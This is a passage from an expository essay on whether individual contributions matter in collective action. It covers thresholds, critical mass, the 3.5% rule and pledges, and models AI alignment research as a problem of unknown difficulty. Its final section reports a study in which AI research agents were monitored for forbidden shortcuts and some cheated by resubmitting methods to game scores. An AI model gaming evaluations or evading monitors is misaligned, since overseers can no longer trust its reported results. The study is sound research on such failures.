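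Evidential decision theorists also face a difficulty, because a voter who has seen polls and past results may learn very little about other voters from her own decision. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies that results in swing states remain uncertain despite the polls, and that polling can reveal how similar other voters are to her. It also cites evidence that members of a demographic group tend to vote alike. But the voter already knows which groups she belongs to. Her decision is new evidence only if something she hasn't taken into account affects both her and the others, such as a change of mood late in the campaign. If she notices that mood in herself before deciding, her decision may give her no new evidence.

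Psychologists have found that people estimate the popularity of a choice more accurately after saying what they would choose themselves. This suggests that a person's own choice carries some information about what others will choose, but it doesn't show how much that choice adds once she has seen the polls. The mood that leads her to vote might also bring out Donald's supporters, which would cancel part of the good news. The size of the correlation between her choice and other people's therefore matters as much as the choice of decision theory, and nobody has measured it in the form relevant to the argument.

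### Long-term plans

Soon (2021), in *An intrapersonal, intertemporal solution to an interpersonal dilemma*, looks for a reason to contribute in the commitments people already have. Her example is a runner, Hera, who wants to run a six-minute mile in a year's time and must train on at least 70 days to do it. Early in the year, she can skip a run on any busy day because plenty of days remain. If she keeps skipping runs, she may have to train on each of the last 70 days, when a single illness would ruin her chances. Her commitment to the goal gives her a reason to run on ordinary days, even though no particular run seems to matter.

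Soon extends this to groups. One rower in a crew of eight could ease off slightly without any noticeable effect, but a rower committed to winning doesn't ask whether each stroke will be decisive. Similarly, Soon argues, someone committed to preventing a collective harm is inconsistent if she refuses to take part in the actions that would prevent it. The argument applies only while the outcome is still open, and only to people who have the commitment. They can weaken it or give it up, but then they can no longer think of themselves as committed to that good.

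The comparison with Hera is weaker than it looks. She controls all 70 runs, so her plan can determine whether she reaches the total, but a donor's plan to give does not make other people give. The donor's commitment to the goal requires the gift only if giving is a way of pursuing that goal, which is in doubt. Someone committed to relieving thirst could honour that commitment at least as well by giving to a different appeal that is closer to its target.

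## Critical mass and contributions that bring in others

A gift that other people can see might lead them to give too. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that one person's choice doesn't affect how many others contribute, so it doesn't matter when she contributes, as it didn't for the butcher's customers. But if people decide one after another and look at how many have already acted, an early contribution can change the final total by much more than one.

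The general formula needs a second term to allow for this. Let *K* be the number of people who contribute if she doesn't, and let *R* be the number who join only because she does. Writing E for an average weighted by probability, her expected difference is

E[*v*(*K* + 1) − *v*(*K*)] + E[*v*(*K* + 1 + *R*) − *v*(*K* + 1)].

The first term is the direct effect of her contribution, and the second is its indirect effect through the people she brings in. If her contribution discourages others from contributing, *R* is negative. Someone who cares about everyone equally also has to subtract the burden that contributing places on the followers.

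### Accelerating and decelerating returns

In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, the sociologists Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) argue that early and late contributions play different roles depending on how the chance of success rises with the total. They distinguish decelerating returns, where each contribution adds less than the one before, from accelerating returns, where each adds more. They illustrate this with residents phoning city hall about a pothole. The city responds quickly to a middle-class neighbourhood and slowly to a poor one with little political influence.

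| Neighbourhood | Calls | Chance of repair afterwards | Average gain per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-class | 1st | 40% | 40 points |
| Middle-class | 2nd | 70% | 30 points |
| Middle-class | 3rd to 6th | 90% | 5 points |
| Poor | 1st to 20th | 1% | 0.05 points |
| Poor | 21st to 40th | 10% | 0.45 points |
| Poor | 41st to 60th | 90% | 4 points |

In the middle-class neighbourhood, the first call makes the next one less worthwhile, so a neighbour who would have phoned may not bother. The first caller's indirect effect is then negative, even though her call seems to achieve the most. If her call replaces his, her expected difference is zero, as in the pre-emption cases.

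Decelerating returns also make the order of contributions matter. The keenest people tend to go first and use up the easy gains, and then nobody else cares enough to continue. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, this order reduced total contributions by as much as 20–30% compared with having the least interested go first. A keen donor can avoid this by promising to match smaller gifts, which makes the others give before she does.

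In the poor neighbourhood, the first 20 callers together add only one percentage point, but they bring the total closer to the range where a call is worth making. Here the indirect effect is positive and may be most of what an early caller achieves. Late callers have a large direct effect, but only because others called before them.

Oliver and colleagues work out the difference this makes for Jones, who lives in a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes. The local school is about to close, which would reduce the homes' total value by $20 million. Spending $100,000 on a lawyer would certainly save the school, but smaller sums achieve disproportionately little. Jones stands to lose $30,000 and has $10,000 to give. If he gives first and nobody follows, he raises the chance of success by 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him, so he loses $9,532 on balance. If his gift leads others to give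 the remaining $90,000, he gains $20,000.

Jones's difficulty comes partly from self-interest. To someone who counts every homeowner's losses, a 1.56-percentage-point rise in the chance of saving $20 million is worth $312,000, far more than the $10,000 it costs. That $312,000 is less than a sixth of the gift's proportional share of $2 million. So an early contribution with accelerating returns can be well worth making for its direct effect alone, even though that effect is much smaller than the average.

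This is a theoretical model, and it assumes that everyone knows the shape of the curve and what everyone else has given. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, Oliver and Marwell later reviewed the journal articles that cited their theory and found that most cited it gratuitously or took a single point from it.

### Granovetter's crowd

Oliver and colleagues took the assumption that people respond to earlier contributions from Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. Granovetter gives each person a threshold of their own, the number of others who must act before he or she will. (This is a fact about a person, so it is called a *personal threshold* here to keep it apart from the total at which an outcome changes.)

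He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the crowd is almost identical, but the riot ends after the first window breaks because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

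In the first crowd, nearly everybody makes a large difference. If the person with threshold 40 had stayed home, only the 40 people with lower thresholds would have rioted, making the riot 60 people smaller. On average, one person's absence would shrink the riot by 50.5 people, although the average effect is one rioter per person. The individual differences add up to 5,050 in a riot of 100 because each late joiner depends on everyone who joined earlier. The usual link between a contribution's expected difference and its average effect therefore fails when people react to one another, and here the average effect understates what one person does.

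In the second crowd, only the instigator would change the outcome by staying at home. But if one of the two people with threshold 2 had joined early, against his inclination, the other would have followed, then the person with threshold 3, and so on until all 100 were rioting.

People in a real crowd don't know each other's thresholds. Granovetter allows for this by drawing each crowd of 100 at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. About 37% of such crowds contain no instigator, and in another 14% the instigator acts alone, so just over half produce one rioter at most. The average riot in this model has about 12 people. Adding a newcomer who will riot whatever the others do brings in about 12 more people on average, though more than a third of the time nobody follows her. Most of that average comes from the rare crowds in which she sets off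 a large riot.

These numbers depend heavily on how thresholds are distributed. Granovetter also tried normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25. With a standard deviation just below 12.2, about six people riot, and just above it nearly everyone does. He found that the first crowd's riot of 100 is fragile if people pay more attention to friends than to strangers. In most of his simulations with such friendships, the most common outcome was a single rioter.

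Granovetter's model also applies to strikes, migration and the adoption of new technologies, so people who join because others did may be doing good or harm. He notes that the process can also work in reverse, since a few people leaving a crowd may cause others to leave.

### When an act provokes opposition

The model follows people deciding whether to join one side, but a visible act can mobilise the other side as well. For a rough calculation, let each extra supporter of a law be worth *s* by raising its chance of passing, and let each extra opponent lower that chance by the same amount. If one person's act brings in *a* supporters and *b* opponents on average, its expected difference is

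*s* × (1 + *a* − *b*).

With *s* at $500, a protest that brings in three supporters and no opponents is worth $2,000. If it also brings in six opponents, it is worth −$1,000, so it harms the cause. The protester would value it at $500 if she counted only her own support, and at $2,000 if she also counted her followers but overlooked the opponents.

Followers don't automatically make a poor contribution worthwhile either. In the appeal that needs 6,500 gifts, a gift costs 50 units and is expected to add about 9 units of benefit. If it attracts ten more gifts, the expected benefit rises to about 100 units, but the donors' total cost rises to 550. Followers make the contribution worthwhile only if there are enough of them to bring the total near the threshold, or if they would give up little by contributing.

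### Evidence from an experiment on conventions

Testing for a social threshold requires varying the size of a minority while keeping everything else the same. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) did this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them at random into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of members saw a picture of a face, and each member typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their partner's answer, but every group soon settled on one name.

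The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. Each of the experiment's five trials compared a group with less than 25% confederates to one with at least 25%.

- In the five groups with smaller minorities, the largest of them 21%, the attempt failed. By the last round, only 6% of the ordinary members on average were using the new name.
- In the five groups with minorities of 25% to 31%, the new name won over most of the ordinary members. Between 72% and 100% of them were using it by the end.

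In one trial, the successful minority had one more person than the unsuccessful one. One extra person can more easily affect the outcome in groups this small, where each person is 3% to 5% of the membership.

The experiment is good evidence that critical masses can exist, because the researchers set the size of the minority. It is weaker evidence of how large they are in other settings, because there were only ten groups, nobody had a reason to care which name won, and the confederates never wavered, unlike most people who take up a cause. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure. Their model predicts a lower threshold when people remember fewer past encounters, and earlier theories and case studies had suggested figures from 10% to 40%.

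A threshold can also move. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a large laboratory test in which preferences changed gradually, so participants had to keep weighing the benefit of leaving a norm against the pressure to conform.

Even if the critical mass is 25%, one contributor may make little expected difference. In a town of 100,000 people where 5% support a change and that share hardly changes from year to year, one more supporter is very unlikely to be pivotal. She might still bring in others, but the smaller minorities in the experiment gained few converts, and those few eventually went back to the old name.

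### The 3.5% finding

The best-known figure for political movements is 3.5% of the population. Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported in 2013 that no government had withstood a movement that mobilised that share at its peak. The finding drew on a version of the data that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had used to compare 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. An organiser quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) calls the figure "kind of a golden rule" among activists.

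In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), Chenoweth qualifies the rule, writing that the figure describes a sample of past movements and does not guarantee that future ones will succeed. Bahrain's movement of 2011–2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, so it is not a minimum either. Chenoweth thinks that momentum, organisation and leadership probably matter as much as numbers and often come before them.

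Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the data leave out some failed nonviolent uprisings, which would make large movements look more successful than they were. The same year, Kyle Matthews objected to climate campaigners using the figure in democracies, because the data mainly concern the overthrow of autocratic governments. In 2025 Richard Seifman, formerly of the World Bank, cited Brunei as a failure alongside Bahrain. Chenoweth attributes both failures to the countries being small monarchies with powerful foreign allies. That is plausible, but it means the number needed depends on the government a movement faces.

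Mass movements have also become less successful. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, estimates that about 90% of mass democracy movements since 2010 have been defeated. That figure covers movements of every size, so it doesn't directly test the rule, but it is a reason not to assume that a pattern from the twentieth century still holds.

Even if every movement that reached 3.5% had succeeded, that would not prove that reaching 3.5% causes success. Suppose popular movements draw 4% of the population to their largest march and win 80% of the time, while unpopular ones draw 1% and win 10% of the time. The success rate would be much higher at 4% than at 1%. But if governments fall because soldiers and officials share the public's view, not because of the march, persuading more people to march would change nothing. Causation could also run the other way, since people may march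 in large numbers because a government already looks doomed.

In a 2020 passage that the Commons Library reproduces, Chenoweth describes large-scale participation as usually "the tip of the iceberg" of a movement's public support. An organiser who got 3.5% of the population onto the streets might still lack the wider support that usually accompanies turnout on that scale.

A person deciding whether to march needs to know how much one more marcher raises the chance of success, which the historical comparison does not measure. Marching may well help, by showing officials how many people oppose the government or by encouraging others to join, but the evidence gives no special reason to expect the chance of success to jump at 3.5%.

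### Groups that must reach a target

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set a target so that reaching it really does cause success. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg did so in 2012 with a game modelled on climate negotiations, in which every player lost money unless the group's contributions reached a target. Groups that knew the target generally reached it. When players knew only that it lay within a wide range, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how much they would lose had no such effect. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often succeeded if the range was narrow enough.

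This is consistent with the earlier result that an unknown threshold can make a contribution's expected difference equal to its proportional value, because a contribution can be worth its cost to the group but not to the person making it. Suppose ten players will each lose $15 if the group misses its target, and each contribution costs $1. If everyone knows the target and the others are one contribution short, a player who puts in $1 saves herself $15. If the target is equally likely to be any of 100 numbers, and the current total lies within that range, her $1 reduces her own expected loss by only 15 cents, but it reduces the group's by $1.50.

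A selfish player therefore gives when the target is known and keeps her money when it isn't. A player who cares about all ten players equally has reason to give in both cases. Uncertainty about the threshold thus supports the expected-value reply for altruists, but it removes selfish players' incentive to give, so an altruist must expect fewer others to contribute.

### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge commits a person to contribute only if enough others commit too. In the school example, homeowners could agree that everyone gets their money back unless all of them pay by a deadline. Oliver and colleagues calculate that Jones would give his $10,000 for its direct effect alone only if he stood to lose more than $641,026. If the full $100,000 is committed under such an agreement, a potential loss of just over $10,000 is enough. They note that a wildcat strike often works the same way,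 because workers can go back to work if too few others have walked out.

Pledges can also make contributing worthwhile for an altruist. In the appeal that needs 6,500 gifts, an ordinary gift costs a donor more than its expected benefit. If the organisers instead collect money only when at least 6,500 people pledge, and she still expects about 5,000 others to give, she pays only if the appeal succeeds. The probability of that is about 0.14%, so her expected cost falls from 50 units to about 0.07. If her pledge is the one that reaches the target, it also commits the other 6,499 donors to pay. Even after subtracting all these payments, her pledge has an expected value of about 6 units.

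So the pledge is worth making if signing takes less than 6 units' worth of effort, even though the unconditional gift was not. It may be worth more than this calculation suggests, because other people have the same reason to sign, and if they act on it, her forecast of 5,000 is too low.

A refund protects her only if the group falls short. If the appeal needed 3,500 gifts and she expected 5,000, it would almost certainly succeed without her, and her pledge would cost nearly 50 units for an expected benefit of about 9. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) analyses an arrangement that avoids this kind of waste too. An organiser asks who is willing to act. If too few people volunteer, nobody acts, and if more than enough volunteer, the organiser picks exactly the required number at random.

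In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, an event needs three helpers from a community of ten. Choosing three members at random fails if one of them would rather lose the event than spend an afternoon helping, since she can refuse. Asking for volunteers first, then choosing three of them, leaves such people out. Each of the three also knows that exactly two others will turn up, so each is pivotal. Battaglini and Palfrey cite several laboratory experiments in which people who could talk beforehand, but could not force one another, came up with similar arrangements on their own.

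Their theory also implies that when the required number of contributors grows faster than the group's size to the power of two thirds, the chance of success eventually falls towards zero, with or without an organiser. A requirement that rises from 100 people in a group of 1,000 to 10,000 in a group of a million grows at exactly that rate, and a requirement set at a fixed percentage of the group grows faster. Organising still helps groups of limited size, including those with thousands of members, because it makes the chance of success fall far more slowly.

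The result applies to members who compare their own cost with their own benefit. As the group grows, each member is less likely to be needed, while her benefit stays the same, so she has less reason to volunteer. For a member who counts everyone's benefit, the larger total can offset her lower chance of being needed, as in elections. But she still needs enough others to volunteer, and if most of them consider only their own benefit, her pledge will probably never take effect.

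## AI safety research as a threshold outcome

An organiser who collects conditional pledges has to know how many people the project requires, but nobody knows how much AI safety research will be enough. Much of this research is about *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Many researchers worry that companies will build systems far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to align them, and that this could end in human extinction. In the simplest version of this worry, there is a threshold of alignment work that researchers must reach before dangerous systems arrive if humanity is to avoid the catastrophe.

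An alignment researcher can then reason like Kagan's shopper. Solving the problem will probably take thousands of people many years, so her own year of work is very unlikely to determine whether it is solved in time. That chance is harder to estimate than the chance that one vote decides an election, because there are no past cases to learn from. But an unknown threshold can also support the expected-value reply, as it did for the appeal that might have needed any number of gifts.

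### A model of unknown difficulty

Let *D* be the total work the problem requires, measured in researcher-years (one person's full-time work for a year), and let *R* be the work researchers complete in time. They succeed if *R* is at least *D*. One more researcher-year is pivotal only if *D* lies just above *R*, so its expected difference is

*V* × *f*(*R*),

where *V* is the value of avoiding the catastrophe and *f*(*R*) is the probability density of *D* at *R*. The density is roughly the chance that the very next researcher-year reaches the threshold.

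Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, and in an earlier post in the same series, developed a model for problems of this kind. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. Nobody can guess the difficulty of these problems even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating *D* as *log-uniform* over a plausible range, which means that every doubling of the total effort within the range is equally likely to bring success. If the range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance that *R* researcher-years are enough is

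ln(*R*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

and one more researcher-year adds 1/(*R* × ln(*y*/*x*)).

In most research, extra work helps by bringing the solution sooner. Cotton-Barratt estimates that a dollar spent on fusion research yields about $22 of benefit, assuming a solution is worth $1 trillion a year. In the alignment model, an earlier solution helps only if it would otherwise have come too late. Suppose 2,000 researchers are working on the problem when they solve it. One extra researcher-year beforehand brings the solution forward by 1/2,000 of a year, or a little over four hours. That extra work prevents a catastrophe only if dangerous systems would have arrived during those four hours.

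### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose *D* is log-uniform between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, and researchers complete 20,000 in time.

- The chance of success is ln(20)/ln(10,000), or about 33%.
- One more researcher-year adds 1/(20,000 × 9.21), or about 1 in 184,000.
- The average effect of the 20,000 researcher-years is 33% divided by 20,000, or about 1 in 61,000.

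The expected difference is therefore about a third of the average effect, but it can still be large. If failure would kill all eight billion people now alive, one researcher-year would save about 43,000 lives in expectation.

The two figures differ because returns diminish as more work is done. With 10,000 researcher-years instead of 20,000, the chance of success would be 25%, so half the work gives about three quarters of the chance. The forum post *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* originally overlooked this when it estimated a researcher's impact by dividing the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would, and the author added a correction.

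The result depends only weakly on the upper end of the range. If the problem might take up to 100 million researcher-years instead of 10 million, one more researcher-year raises the chance of success by 1 in 230,000 instead of 1 in 184,000. Cotton-Barratt regards this as fortunate, because the upper limit is mostly guesswork. The amount of work completed, *R*, matters much more, since the expected difference is inversely proportional to it.

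Cotton-Barratt also adjusts for work that has already failed to solve the problem. If the first 10,000 researcher-years have not been enough, *D* must be above 10,000. The chance that 20,000 will be enough then falls from 33% to 10%, but the chance added by one more researcher-year rises slightly, to 1 in 138,000. Evidence that a problem is difficult can therefore strengthen the reason to work on it. The adjustment assumes that researchers would recognise a solution if they had one.

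Later models add a choice about when to spend money. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes that everyone dies unless donors have paid for enough research by the time artificial general intelligence (AGI) appears. Both the required spending and the date of AGI are uncertain, and donors can invest their money until they need it. With an even chance of AGI by 2050, the best plan in this model spends at most about 3% of capital a year. With an even chance within ten years, the best plan spends 5% a year for the first decade. The model also assumes that money can buy research instantly, which is unrealistic, according to the post.

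*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) replaces the sharp threshold with an S-shaped curve, on which the chance of success rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. In its model, spending builds up both research and influence over AI developers. With the paper's best-guess inputs, a starting budget of $4 billion gives a 31.7% chance of success, after a discount for other disasters, and 10% more money raises it to 33.2%. That gain of 1.5 percentage points is about half the average for each tenth of the original budget, which is about 3.2 points. The effect of extra money is closer to the average here than in the log-uniform example, but the inputs to both are guesses.

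### How much work people have done

The best available headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. He estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. One commenter thought the count was probably much too low, and McAleese agreed to add some organisations he had missed.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of the total work done so far. The whole field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. For a field that grows steadily at a rate *g*, Cotton-Barratt calculates the total by dividing the current year's work by 1 − 1/(1 + *g*). With 1,100 people and 40% growth, that is about 3,900 researcher-years. The true figure would be higher if the field grew more slowly in its early years, since more work would then have been done before the current year.

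A 2026 forum post, *How hard a problem is alignment*, uses a wider definition that includes academics and others who spend at least a quarter of their time on safety. It estimates between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a middle estimate of about 10,000. These figures are based on rough estimates from AI chatbots, whose answers differed by large factors. A total of 3,900 is near the bottom of this range.

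From 3,900 researcher-years in 2025, continued growth of 40% a year would bring the total to 20,000 around 2030. If dangerous systems arrived at the end of 2027 instead, the total would be about 7,500. Under the same log-uniform forecast, the chance of success would then be only 22%, but one more researcher-year would raise it by about 1 in 70,000. A shorter deadline makes success less likely but increases the value of each researcher-year completed before it.

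### How hard researchers think the problem is

The log-uniform forecast represents the view of someone with very little idea how hard alignment is. The table compares it with three more confident forecasts. In each of these, the logarithm of *D* follows a bell curve, and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of three in *D*.

| Forecast of the work required | Chance that 20,000 researcher-years are enough | Added by one more |
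|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 1,000 to 10 million | 33% | 1 in 184,000 |
| Median 20,000 | 50% | 1 in 55,000 |
| Median 1,000 | 99.7% | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Median 3.5 million | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 3.5 billion |

Someone confident that the problem is easy thinks researchers have almost certainly done enough, while someone confident that it is extremely hard thinks they will almost certainly fall short. On either view, the threshold is far from the expected total, as it is for Richard's T-shirt customers, so one more researcher-year has little chance of being pivotal.

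Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former researcher at the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, is close to the first view. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he left his job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thinks current strategies will be enough. One reason is that language models already learn a good deal about human values from their training text. Another is that AI has improved gradually, which lets researchers fail many times and learn from their mistakes. In his essay *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he says he is not fully convinced.

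Transformer also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. If another 10,000 researcher-years could remove a remaining 5% risk, each would lower the chance of extinction by an average of 1 in 200,000, about the same as the expected difference in the illustrative calculation. For that figure to be negligible, an optimist would have to be far more confident than Dalrymple that AI won't cause extinction.

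At the other extreme, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that people's values and intentions are too ambiguous to give alignment a complete target, and that even a well-specified target would not allow general guarantees. It recommends making institutions more resilient now instead of waiting for a solution that may never come. If no amount of work can solve the problem, *D* is infinite and, in the model, every researcher-year makes an expected difference of zero. The paper still says alignment research has value, which makes sense if partial progress can reduce harm.

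Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the problem, is also very pessimistic, though he doesn't claim that it is impossible. Transformer reports that he fears researchers will not have enough time to learn from failures before AGI arrives. According to *How hard a problem is alignment*, he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute once had hopes for mathematical approaches and now focus more on persuading people to pause AI development. That fits the model, because a delay could add many researcher-years at once in a situation where one extra researcher-year would almost certainly achieve nothing.

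Many researchers hold views between these extremes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the risk depends heavily on how much people try to reduce it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also become better aligned, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. On all three views, there is a sizeable chance that further work matters.

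*How hard a problem is alignment* tries to put such views on a common scale, taken from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic. It estimates, using the same chatbot method as before, that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and that the Apollo programme, including the rocketry leading up to it, took about 3.5 million. The author thinks alignment is harder than steam engine safety and probably easier than Apollo, and guesses that researchers have done 10–20% of the work. If they have put in 3,600 to 27,000 person-years so far, the total would be 18,000 to 270,000.

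If *D* were log-uniform over that range, 20,000 researcher-years would have only a 4% chance of being enough, but one more would raise that chance by about 1 in 54,000. This expected difference is higher than under the wider range because the forecast puts more probability close to *R*. But it would be zero if *R* were outside the range, for example at 17,000 researcher-years.

A little doubt about a confident forecast changes the result a great deal, as it did for the appeal's most distant threshold. Someone who accepts the Apollo-sized forecast but gives 10% weight to the log-uniform one should put the chance at about 1 in 1.8 million, nearly 2,000 times the figure from the confident forecast alone. Informed people disagree so much that giving the wider forecast no weight is hard to justify.

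### One threshold or many partial gains

Cotton-Barratt admits that a single threshold is a simplification. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares AI safety with nuclear or air safety, where engineers add one precaution after another until the result is safe enough. It contrasts this with the view that alignment depends on one deep discovery, like the solution to a famous open problem in mathematics.

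*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the gradual case, in which safety research builds up a stock of knowledge and every fixed addition to the stock halves the monthly risk from a given system. Gan starts from an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75% chance of catastrophe if a company developed AI at full speed. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the monthly risks, so 75% corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. If researchers had enough knowledge from the start to halve *H*, the chance would fall to 50%. Halving *H* again would lower the chance to 29%, and a third halving would lower it to 16%.

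In this model, every contribution reduces the risk a little, and nobody has to be pivotal. If the model is right, a researcher who doubts that her year of work matters is wrong to assume that only a pivotal contribution would make a difference. The size of her effect is still very uncertain because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk.

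A rule can create a threshold even when the danger itself has none. Gan considers a ceiling on the monthly risk that an AI company may impose. In the paper's main scenario, the final system would pose about 57 times the permitted risk without further safety knowledge, so researchers need to halve the risk about 5.8 times before a deadline. After five halvings, the system would be 32 times safer but would still exceed the ceiling.

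Conversely, researchers may have to solve several problems, and solving only some of them may be worth little. Cotton-Barratt notes that one part of a research question may contain nearly all of its difficulty, so progress on the other parts hardly helps. Suppose alignment has two independent parts, both necessary, and researchers put 20,000 researcher-years into each. If each part has the log-uniform forecast from the illustration, the chance of solving both is about 11%. One more researcher-year on either part helps only if researchers also solve the other, so it raises the chance of solving both by about 1 in 566,000.

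### Whether researcher-years are interchangeable

The model weights every researcher-year equally, but Ord (2014) argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the value of work depends greatly on when people do it. Early research on a distant threat may address the wrong danger or duplicate what others would have done anyway, and later researchers may have better tools. Ord thought that specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later, but that recruiting people or improving the field's direction could be worth ten times as much early on.

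These differences change the expected difference proportionally. In the illustration, work worth a tenth of a normal researcher-year adds 1 in 1.84 million, while a year of recruiting that leads to ten additional researcher-years adds about 1 in 18,000. Ord's case for postponing specific research rested on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. That case is much weaker for someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years, because recruits then have less time to contribute and researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones.

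Some work also has to happen in sequence. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where one storey has to be finished before the next is started. If alignment requires a long series of discoveries, a thousand people working for one year may achieve much less than a hundred people working for ten. In that case, the model's estimate of what late recruits can add is too high, and the time left may matter more than the number of researchers.

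Researchers also differ in ability. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* expects most of the impact to come from a handful of people. The post replies that someone who doesn't know where she will rank should use the average contribution, which the best researchers pull up, rather than a typical researcher's. Once she has evidence about her own ability, she should use that instead.

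The same discussion suggests that a small field may have accelerating returns. One commenter imagines a brilliant researcher who could never solve alignment alone, although a whole organisation might. In the table's forecast with a median of 3.5 million researcher-years, returns accelerate until the field has completed about 1 million. Under that forecast, most of the value of an early contribution would come from the people it brings into the field.

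### Displacement and faster AI progress

Taking a job in alignment does not necessarily add a full researcher-year to the total. If the organisation would otherwise have hired someone 80% as productive, who now leaves the field, the hire adds only a fifth of a researcher-year. The chance in the illustration then falls from 1 in 184,000 to about 1 in 920,000. If the other candidate instead takes an alignment job that would have stayed empty, the field does not lose their work.

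*Expected impact of a career in AI safety* argues that displacement is less of a problem in alignment than in most fields because alignment has so much room to grow. This argument is more convincing when good candidates are scarce than when money is scarce, as the post partly acknowledges. An organisation that can afford only one researcher will hire only one, even if two good people apply. Donors can displace one another too. Cotton-Barratt notes that new funding for a problem may lead other funders to spend their money elsewhere, or may attract more money to it.

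Safety research can also make dangerous systems arrive sooner, for example if a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful. In the earlier calculation, one extra researcher-year brought the solution forward by about four hours. If the work also brings dangerous systems forward by four hours, the effects cancel, and if it brings them forward by a day, it does more harm than good. Nobody can measure effects this small for one researcher, but the comparison shows how little acceleration would cancel the benefit.

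The evidence that this happens is mostly anecdotal. In the comments on the same post, a reader quotes the grantmaker Alexander Berger, who cites the scientist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that concern about AI risk helped bring about the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, and so sped up AI progress. Berger does not say that Nielsen is right. The suggestion is about publicity for the risk, and a particular research project may have no such effect. The reader adds that safety research could give decision-makers a false sense of security.

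### What automated research changes

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. (Two of the three authors have Anthropic affiliations.) They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and *sycophancy*, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, the experiment worked as follows:

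1. Five agents read a shared survey of earlier research, and each proposed a way to train the failure out of a small AI model.
2. A monitor checked the agents' code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying the answers of a stronger model.
3. Each agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and disqualified it if the model had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
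5. The agents saw one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The version that Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%.

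For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. In a more direct test of what a human adds, the agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human's idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

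The results apply only to failures that someone already knows how to measure. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to how a model behaves in use, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts, but they warn that agents trying harder to avoid detection might do more damage.

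The effect on a human's marginal contribution depends on how human and automated work combine. The title of another post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, names two possibilities, which give very different answers in the illustrative calculation:

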